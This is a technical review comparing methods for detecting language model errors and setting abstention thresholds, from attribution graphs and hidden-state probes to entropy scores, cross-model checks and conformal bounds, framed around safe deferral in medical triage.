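1. Replace the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders. A transcoder is a network that imitates a block's output but works through 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for any token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as multiplication.
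2. Build an attribution graph for each reasoning step. Starting from the likeliest next tokens at the end of the step, the method works backwards and records how much each active feature and input token contributed.
3. Cut the graph down to the parts that carry most of the influence (80%, for example) and describe it with a fixed list of numbers. Some are simple counts, together with the probability of the top token and the entropy of the model's output. Others summarise the features' activations and influence. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as how densely its parts are connected and how short the path is from prompt to output.
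4. Train a gradient-boosted classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

Attribution spread is one of the inputs to these detectors. The inputs include the standard deviation of the activations and measures of whether a few hubs carry most of the influence.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with three tasks: arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false), and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A larger Llama model labelled each step as right or wrong. For the two artificial tasks, a program also checked the steps, and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed.

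| Task | Steps that are wrong | AUROC | Best baseline's AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.371 |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.792 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.796 |

The best baseline was always a score computed from the output alone. The arithmetic result is impressive, but the GSM8K result would be of little use for deferral. About 66 of every 1,000 GSM8K steps are wrong. To catch 63 of them, the system would also flag 744 correct steps, so a reviewer would read 807 of the 1,000 steps.

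The classifier's inputs include the output's probability and entropy, so some of its success could come from output uncertainty. An ablation on arithmetic, in which the researchers removed one family of measurements at a time, suggests that most of its success has another source. AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.896 without the family that contains the output statistics, to 0.883 without the measurements of activations and influence, and to 0.909 without those of the graph's shape. The graph's shape mattered least, which fits poorly with the paper's references to "structural fingerprints".

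There is no such ablation for GSM8K, where the lead over the best baseline is much smaller. None of the baselines was a classifier trained on several output scores together, so the comparison is partly between trained and untrained methods.

The GSM8K results also raise doubt about whether a classifier is needed. Zhao and colleagues show five single measurements whose values differ between right and wrong steps, with what they call a medium-to-large effect size. By the usual convention, this means the averages differ by about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. If the values follow bell curves of equal width, each measurement alone would have an AUROC of about 0.64 to 0.71, while the full classifier reached 0.70. This is only a rough estimate because the paper gives no AUROC for any single measurement, but on word problems one well-chosen measurement might do nearly as well as the full classifier.

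One of the five is the total number of active features. The transcoders allow a fixed number per token, so this total should rise with the amount of text, and longer problems give a model more chances to make mistakes. On arithmetic, the method kept its lead when the researchers compared only expressions with the same number of operators, so problem size probably doesn't explain the lead there. They didn't run a similar check on GSM8K.

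A further experiment took the graph from the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being judged. AUROC dropped to 0.860 on arithmetic but stayed at 0.703 on GSM8K. On word problems, then, the classifier seems to detect points where a mistake is likely rather than the mistake itself. This could still be useful for deferral, which depends more on identifying risky cases than on diagnosing what went wrong.

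### Transfer, repair and cost

Zhao and colleagues also tried each classifier on the tasks it had not seen:

| Trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on Boolean | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
| Boolean | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.444 |
| GSM8K | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.905 | 0.652 | 0.706 |
| Nothing (best baseline) | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.626 |

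Of the six transfers to a new task, only the one from arithmetic to Boolean beat the best untrained score. Two scored below 0.5, so the pattern for "wrong" in one task was weakly associated with "right" in the other. This supports the case against fixed rules, because a fixed rule about the graph would have the same trouble, but it also counts against the trained classifier. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, but that helps only if developers can foresee the kinds of case the system will meet.

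The paper's most striking result is that the researchers could correct the model's arithmetic errors by changing individual features. When asked to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication step. In that step's graph, the researchers found a very active feature in the last layer that responds to multiplication. They set it to zero and reran the model from that point. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In a second example, they strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model stopped treating a leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1.

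These repairs show that the features influence what the model writes, but not that the measurements behind the classifier, such as density or average influence, cause errors. In both cases the researchers knew the right answer and used it to choose the feature, and they give no success rate over a larger set.

Even if the method worked everywhere, it would be hard to run. It requires training a transcoder for every layer and building a graph for every reasoning step. Zhao and colleagues say this takes orders of magnitude more computation than simpler detectors, and they present the method as a scientific instrument rather than a tool to deploy.

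*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to lines of code written by Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open model. AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.722 for C++ and 0.681 for Java, while none of the baselines, all untrained, exceeded 0.60. A classifier trained on one programming language and tested on another scored between 0.532 and 0.622. This is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, although He, Zhao and colleagues call it robust generalisation.

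The pattern in their plots also seems to differ between maths and code. In maths, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside a wider spread of right ones, while in code the right lines formed the cluster and the wrong ones spread more widely. He and colleagues describe the two findings as consistent, but they point in opposite directions, since an unusual graph would suggest a right step in maths and a wrong line in code.

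*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) also reports that, for answers based on retrieved documents, the graphs of right and wrong answers differ in shape. For these answers, where the attribution goes may matter more than how spread out it is. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) build a graph whose nodes are passages of text. They observed that made-up passages depend more on what the model has just written and less on the documents. Measures of spread would miss this because they ignore where attribution falls. Their detector gives each passage, along with the passages it depended on most, to a small language model already trained to judge whether two texts agree. The graph therefore serves partly to choose which texts to compare, and much of the detector's remaining performance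 may come from ordinary fact-checking.

### Probes on hidden states

A probe works directly from the activations at one layer (about 4,000 numbers in a model of this size), without using the graph. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, or passes the activations through a very small network. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe needs almost no extra computation.

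The results of Zhao and colleagues count against probes but do not settle whether they are useful. Their two probes had AUROCs between 0.529 and 0.560 on all three tasks, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Oddly, the best layer on Boolean expressions and GSM8K was the embedding layer, which represents the words before the model has done any computation with them. Errors were also scarce. The Boolean set, for example, has only about 250 wrong steps, very few for a classifier with thousands of inputs.

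Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had far better results in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They studied models trained to reason at length, which often reach several tentative answers before settling on one. They split the reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another model judge whether each tentative answer was correct, and trained a probe to predict this from the last hidden state of each piece. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on a set of harder maths problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high enough reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

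The probe's scores were also fairly well calibrated. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual accuracy within bins of similar scores. Zhang and colleagues describe it as below 0.1 throughout, but their results include values up to 0.14. On forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an error of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Forecasts the model stated with 93% confidence came true only 70% of the time.

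The probes may have failed in one study and succeeded in the other partly because the studies used different models. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Zhao and colleagues used, the probe did much worse. That model was not trained to reason at length. So the graph method has beaten probes only on a model where probes are weak. It is unknown whether it would still beat them on a reasoning model, which is the result that would justify the computation it requires.

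Probes may also rely on shortcuts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states add anything to simpler signals, using models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Two of these signals are solution length and token probability, since long solutions and those written with low token probabilities are wrong more often. Once the comparison also included question difficulty, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little when the probe had to rank different questions, though they could still separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question.

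The first result matters more for deferral, because the system has to choose between different questions. A probe that only estimates difficulty could still be useful, since new patients don't come with difficulty ratings. But it would be no better than any other estimate of difficulty, including one made from the text of the question.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs very few resources. The researchers used fifty questions to compute the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, then subtracted the wrong average from the right one. They scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along the resulting direction. The AUROC was 0.693, against 0.578 for the answer's log-probability. However, the researchers supplied the answers, so this tests whether a model's activations distinguish right from wrong text,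 not whether they reveal the model's own mistakes. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so these figures are best treated as provisional.

A probe can also detect a cause of error instead of the error itself. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. It scored up to 0.96 on macro-F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the probe was using more than the wording. Answers from the wrong source had error rates up to 70% higher. A triage system might use such a probe to flag advice that ignored the patient's message, but a model can use the right source and still get the answer wrong.

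### When a question has no answer

Sometimes the reason to abstain lies in the question, because the model doesn't have the information it needs. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, looked for this with a fixed direction, an approach they took from *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025). They gave Qwen2.5-7B passages with questions, half of which the passage could not answer, and compared the average hidden states h of the two groups at one layer:

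$$d = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{unanswerable}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{answerable}), \qquad s(x) = \frac{d \cdot h(x)}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The system abstains when the score s(x) is above a threshold. Luo and colleagues compared this with asking the model whether the passage contained enough information, and with two trained alternatives. One of these learns to edit the model's activations and the other (LoRA) adds a small set of trainable weights. The figures are the share of questions judged correctly, averaged over four datasets:

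| Method | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained edit to activations | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Asking the model | 71.3% | 71.3% |

The two most flexible methods did best on data like their training data and worst on other data, where both did worse than simply asking the model. This is evidence against relying on a classifier to find the pattern. A more flexible classifier learns more patterns that are specific to its training data, while a method that only averages two groups of activations has little capacity to do so.

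The direction's average advantage over asking the model is less secure than it appears. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia, the two tied at 85.6%. Most of the gain came from two sets of questions that require several facts, where asking did little better than chance. Luo and colleagues also set the direction's threshold at the median score of the new dataset, which works because exactly half of the questions were unanswerable by design. A clinic wouldn't know what share of its questions were unanswerable. The model's own replies got no such adjustment, so part of the gap may come from the threshold rather than the hidden states.

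Even so, a model's internal computation clearly contains information about whether a question is answerable, so it is puzzling that models answer unanswerable questions so readily. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* looks for the reason in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It measures the gap between a model's tendency to answer and its tendency to abstain. This gap separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but the tendency to answer was still stronger on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

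To find the components responsible, the researchers gave every attention head and feed-forward layer a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They tuned all the dials together so that the gap grew on answerable questions and shrank on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once with a constant pressure towards 1 and once with a pressure towards 0. They labelled components that stayed off despite the pressure towards 1 "abstention-promoting", and those that stayed on despite the pressure towards 0 "commitment-promoting". Components that followed the pressure were irrelevant. The two labelled groups made up about 5% of a typical model.

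The commitment-promoting components tended to be in earlier layers and the abstention-promoting ones in later layers. The researchers conclude that a model builds up a commitment to answer, and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it. The results of amplifying each group fit this account. When the researchers multiplied the output of the commitment-promoting group by 10, the models almost never abstained wrongly. When they multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting group by 1,000, the models still answered many unanswerable questions.

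The results of removing components fit the account of an early push and a late correction less well. Without the commitment-promoting group, the models should have abstained more, but 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. The paper attributes this to these components also carrying the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. If so, "commitment-promoting" is a misleading name for them, and the account is too simple.

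*Not One Belief* (2026) reviews studies that suggest another explanation. In one, pushing a model's activations along the direction for its stated confidence changed how often it abstained. In another, the direction for stated confidence was nearly perpendicular to the one a probe uses to predict accuracy. If both results hold in the same model, abstention depends on a signal that contains little of the model's information about whether the answer is right. The review also warns that a probe can learn a task by itself, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe finds.

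A detector can use the information even if the model doesn't. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* trains a small network on the contributions of the labelled components and reaches an average AUROC of 0.864. The gap alone reaches 0.782 on the same test questions, and an existing detector that reads the full activations reaches about 0.84. Finding the circuit therefore gives a small improvement over an ordinary detector. The network's accuracy was 12.2 points higher than that of the model's own decisions, but this overstates the benefit because the network's threshold was tuned, while the gap's was fixed at zero.

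Most of the improvement was also in the less dangerous kind of error. The share of answerable questions on which the system abstained fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The paper's main text doesn't report the matching share of unanswerable questions that the system answered. If half of the questions were unanswerable, as the other figures suggest, the accuracy of 81.4% implies that this share fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as advice to wait a day or two when a patient needs an emergency department.

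## The case for uncertainty read from outputs

With only an ordinary customer's access, a clinic that wants to check ChatGPT Health's advice can ask the same question ten times, ask for a confidence estimate, or put the question to a different model. It can't train a probe on the model, because OpenAI doesn't release the weights.

Outputs also contain the advice the patient reads. Comparing ten sampled answers shows whether that advice varies, whereas Snyder and colleagues' attributions mostly explained why a response began with a line break.

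Finally, outputs may already contain most of what a detector could find inside the model. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered multiple-choice questions about obscure facts (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026). The probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the probability of the chosen option. In a follow-up, Kumaran probed Gemma 4 31B just after it answered and got an AUROC of about 0.66, close to that of three output-based scores combined (*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, 2026). Both experiments used the same set of trivia questions, so the result may not carry over to medical advice.

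### Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The simplest score is the maximum of these, the probability of the likeliest token. Token entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$h = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

Here p_v is the probability of token v. Suppose the likeliest token has a probability of 0.6. If one alternative has the other 0.4, the entropy is 0.67, but if four alternatives have 0.1 each, it is 1.23. The maximum probability is 0.6 in both cases. Neither score needs an extra model call, though some providers don't return token probabilities.

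An answer with several tokens has several entropies, which researchers usually average. In "see a doctor within 48 hours", most of the words are predictable, so the average could hide real doubt about "48". Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, therefore combine the average with the maximum in their Calibrated Entropy Score:

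1. Collect the token entropies from a set of earlier answers, and let F(z) be the share of them that are at most z.
2. For a new answer, find the mean token entropy and the highest one.
3. Look up both values and take their geometric mean:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F(h_{\text{mean}})\cdot F(h_{\text{max}})}$$

If the mean is higher than 80% of the earlier entropies and the maximum is higher than 98% of them, the score is √(0.80 × 0.98), or 0.89. A high score means an error is likely.

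Villani and colleagues tested this on ten models and eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. Another model judged which answers were wrong. The score beat semantic entropy, which needs several answers to each question, in 72% of the combinations. These are the AUROCs for two of the models, averaged over the eight sets:

| Score | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
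| Calibrated Entropy Score | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Average token entropy | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Semantic entropy from counts alone | 0.655 | 0.624 |

Plain token entropy accounts for most of the success. The new score adds about 0.005, and its formula had the best average rank of the 44 variants the researchers tried, so a lead this small could come from selecting the best variant. They also measured AUROC on the same answers they used to obtain F, but this matters less because the version in the table uses no labels.

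The score is weak on answers shorter than ten tokens. If the answer is a single letter, as in the ChatGPT Health test, the mean and the maximum are equal, and the score ranks answers exactly as token entropy does.

### Semantic entropy

Token entropy also rises when a model is unsure only about how to phrase its answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, remove this effect by measuring entropy over meanings:

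1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one entails the other. A language model judges this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

A simpler version, for models that don't reveal probabilities, uses the share of answers in each group.

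One of their examples is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The right answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but a model may say G12C on one run and G12D on the next. Suppose ten runs gave these answers:

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Another protein, EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

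The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would have been 0 if all ten answers had meant G12C, however they were worded. An entropy over the exact wording would be 2.30 in both cases if no two answers were worded identically.

The method's result depends on how it groups the answers. In one of the paper's examples, some answers gave a launch date as "1 October 1998" and others as "1998". The second doesn't entail the first, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

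Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state. They also adapted it to longer text by splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. They generated questions that each claim would answer, then checked whether new answers agreed with the claim. A triage message makes several claims, so this version would suit it better than one score for the whole message.

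The method requires a lot of computation. It takes ten extra answers, and grouping them takes between 18 entailment checks (if all ten agree) and 90 (if no two do). In the comparison by Villani and colleagues, it did no better than token entropy. The two studies used different models and settings, so they don't contradict each other, but the 0.790 from 2024 may not be typical of newer models.

### Asking the model

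Another approach is to have the model evaluate its own answer. In the P(True) method, the model first produces several answers, then takes them as input along with its main answer and classifies the main answer as true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "true". Farquhar and colleagues put up to 20 solved examples in the prompt and got an AUROC of 0.698, though the method seemed to improve with model size.

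Asking a model to state its confidence, in words or as a percentage, takes only one short call and no access to probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored 15 leading models on 200 questions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Two models did better than the human tester. Several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Training can help. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of the errors a model still made after training came with low stated confidence.

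A model's stated confidence may not be mainly an estimate of whether its answer is correct. In his follow-up study, Kumaran had models answer questions and state their confidence. He then showed them their answers and asked whether to give each one to a user or to abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across eight models.

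This gap could arise even if confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness, because confidence will predict abstention very well if a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could account for. In four models that don't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (median 0.49). Beyond the answer's probability, stated confidence therefore mostly reflects a tendency to stand by answers.

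For models that reason at length, this doesn't settle which score to use. Their reasoning has often fixed the answer before they write it, so the final token's probability is a poor measure of earlier uncertainty. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than that probability in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make with such models.

### Letting the model decide

A developer could skip the external score and simply tell the model that it may abstain. The DeepMind study by Kumaran and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, tested whether a model's confidence drives that decision. It had four phases:

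1. Models answered 1,000 questions with four options each and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's activations to raise or lower its confidence.
4. They told the models to abstain below a stated confidence, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

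GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it abstained in the second, with an effect about ten times that of question difficulty. Changing Gemma's activations showed that the link is causal. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

So models do use their confidence, but GPT-4o used it badly. Abstaining on 56.6% of the questions raised its accuracy only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it answered. An external threshold on the first-phase probabilities should have done much better. Those probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions, which implies an accuracy of about 94% at the same coverage if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.80, the highest value for such probabilities in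 Kumaran's follow-up, accuracy would still be about 86%. Both estimates are rough. The prompt also encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

Giving the model an explicit threshold didn't solve the problem. According to the model fitted to its behaviour, GPT-4o still abstained half the time when it was 80% confident and the instructed threshold was only 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the same instruction, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, so its response depended heavily on the wording. A clinic that wants to control how often a system abstains would do better to set the threshold outside the model.

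### Training a model to abstain

Training might teach a model to make this decision better. TruthRL, for example, rewards a model with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, from October 2026, compares this with thresholding and separates two ways in which training could reduce errors. If the original model has an error rate of r₀ and the system answers a share c of the questions, then

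$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

G_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold makes it abstain on 30, of which 24 were errors. Then G_dis is 0.80, and 16 of the 70 remaining answers are wrong, a risk of 23%. If training also corrects four of those 16 errors, the risk falls to 17%, although the system is no better at choosing when to abstain.

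Across three models and three sets of factual questions, TruthRL had an average G_dis of 84.3%. A threshold on the original model's average log-probability managed only 59.5%, but a threshold on semantic entropy reached 84.6%. TruthRL still made fewer errors, because it had also learned to answer better. The paper therefore tries training a model only for accuracy and adding a threshold afterwards. These are the average error rates at the coverage of each trained method:

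| Method trained to abstain | Its own error rate | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Even without accuracy training, thresholding on semantic entropy clearly beats two of the three methods. With that training, it roughly ties with TruthRL. The last column is less favourable to outputs, because accuracy training often weakened the Llama model's output signals, while a probe refitted after training held up better.

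Thresholds are also easier to adjust than abstention learned in training. Retraining TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 changed its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. A clinic that wanted more caution during an outbreak could change a threshold the same day.

### Confident errors and split answers

The main weakness of reading uncertainty from outputs is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If all ten answers name the same wrong drug target, semantic entropy is 0, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't address such errors. The man with asthma is nearly such a case, because ChatGPT Health advised him to wait in 13 of 16 runs. If the other three runs agreed with one another, the semantic entropy would be 0.48, about half that of the sotorasib example, where most of the answers were right.

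The reverse also happens, when a model spreads its probability over different wordings of the right answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Saint Basil's Cathedral. Acceptable names for it could begin with "Saint", "St" or "C", and one model gave these openings a combined probability of about 0.50. The most likely single token was "Mos", at 0.31, so the model started on a wrong answer. Token entropy was high partly because the right answer could be worded in several ways. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning might have recovered the right one.

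Yeom and colleagues looked for such cases in nine Qwen and Llama models trained to follow instructions. They called a wrong answer a "commitment failure" if the model had given the possible openings of the right answer a combined probability of at least 0.2. Commitment failures rose from 16% of wrong answers in the smallest models to 47% in Llama 70B.

The paper's subtitle, which describes larger models as misfiring "despite knowing the answer", overstates this result. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model began with an acceptable token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had identified Adam Smith as the answer. The clearer cases, in which the first token was already wrong, made up 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

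In those clearer cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In versions without instruction training, it stayed near 0.30. The largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the others, so size isn't the only difference. In the largest instruction-trained models, the probability of the right answer was mostly no longer split among wordings, and a wrong answer had a higher probability. If this trend continues, a larger share of errors will look confident, and neither token entropy nor resampling will detect them.

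### Asking a second model

A different model may not make the same confident mistake. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first model's answer and measure how improbable it finds each token. With T tokens in the answer and p_v the second model's probabilities, the score is

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

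The score is 1.2 if the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and 10 if it gives them 0.5 and 0.02. The second model only processes the existing answer, so this takes one pass and generates no new text. The first model can be closed, since the method needs only its answer. A simpler alternative is to have the second model answer the question too and check whether the two answers match.

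| Method | Extra work for each question | What it needs from the answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, token entropy, Calibrated Entropy Score | none | token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | one short call | text |
| P(True), with ten sampled answers | ten answers and one short call | text and one token probability |
| Semantic entropy, from counts | ten answers and 18 to 90 entailment checks | text |
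| Second model reads the answer | one pass, no writing | text |
| Second model answers too | one answer | text |

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the reading method had an average AUROC of 0.727 across 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own entropy. The second model didn't have to be much stronger. When Qwen 7B read the answers of OLMo 7B, a model of the same size from another developer, the AUROC was 0.896, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing.

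On GSM8K's maths problems, the gain was small, from 0.584 to 0.623. Comparing final answers did far better, with an AUROC of 0.898 over the pairs that differed clearly in accuracy. But in some of those pairs the second model was right on 90% of the problems and the first on only 24% or 37%, so a user with access to both should use the second. Gorbett and Jana never tested a second model that was less accurate than the first, which is the only kind available to check the best model.

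The method fails when the two models share a gap in their knowledge. Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B were almost equally accurate on a set of trivia questions. With this pair, the method had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.847. Using both scores would give some protection against either failure but cause more false alarms.

For the man with asthma, checking a second model's answer would probably have been enough to flag the case. All six other models given his case chose the emergency department, so any of their answers would have conflicted with ChatGPT Health's usual advice. A clinic could have found the conflict by querying one more model, then passed his case to a clinician without first deciding which model was right.

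## The case for conformal thresholds with error guarantees

Comparing two models' answers gives a yes or no, but most other scores are numbers that need a cut-off. A clinic that picks the cut-off by intuition can't know how many of the answers it lets through are wrong. Conformal methods set the cut-off from labelled cases instead. The case for them doesn't depend on which score is best, because an overseer needs a threshold with a known error rate whichever score the system uses.

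### Prediction sets

The basic method, split conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that would suit a triage test with four options:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model did not see in training.
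2. Give each case a score for how badly the model did on it, such as one minus the probability it gave the right option.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q̂. Here α is the error rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, put every option whose score is at most q̂ into the set.

If no two scores are equal, the set C(X) for a new case X with right answer Y then satisfies

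$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(Y \in C(X)) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The n + 1 counts the new case along with the n calibration cases. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its right option is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions. With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.10, a threshold at the 90th score would include the right option 90/101 of the time, or 89.1%, just short of the 90% target. The formula therefore picks the 91st, which gives 90.1%. This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or the score is poorly chosen, but it requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. A change in the patients or the model can break this.

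Conformal researchers call this probability "coverage", but it isn't the share of inputs a system answers, so "inclusion rate" is clearer here.

A system can use a prediction set to decide when to abstain, by answering if the set has exactly one option and deferring otherwise. Suppose q̂ is 0.85, so the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If a model gave the man with asthma 0.70 for seeing a doctor within 48 hours and 0.25 for the emergency department, the set would contain both and his case would go to a person. If it gave them 0.90 and 0.08, the set would contain only the 48-hour option, and the system would give that wrong answer. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) uses two thresholds instead of one, so that the system can give a single answer, offer several or abstain.

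Free-text answers are harder because nobody can list all the options, so the usual approach is to sample several answers and treat those as the options. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Surface Statistics* that this limits how low α can be set. If none of the sampled answers is right for 12% of questions, no threshold can reach an inclusion rate of 90%.

There is a bigger problem for abstention, which is that the inclusion rate doesn't fix the error rate among the answers given. Suppose 1,000 patients use a system with α = 0.10, and 100 of the sets miss the right option. If only 200 sets contain a single option and all 100 misses are among them, half of the answers are wrong. The guarantee limits how often the system answers and is wrong, as a share of all cases, so the most one can conclude is

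$$\text{selective risk} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\text{coverage}}$$

*ProbeID* (2026) derives the same relation for software agents that must identify the right tool or abstain, and warns that a rule that rarely decides can have a much higher error rate among its decisions than it has overall. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies a threshold to the agreement among a model's sampled lines of reasoning, and it also bounds wrong answers as a share of all questions. A bound on the error rate among answers is more useful to a patient who has received one.

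### Controlling the error rate among answers

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, bound that rate directly. For a given threshold, they count the calibration answers the system would accept (m) and the errors among them (k). They then find the error rate b that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate is b. With δ = 0.05, if the true rate were above b, k or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time, so b is a one-sided 95% upper bound. The user chooses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. This is a binomial confidence bound (Clopper–Pearson), but researchers usually group it with conformal methods because it also makes no assumption about the score.

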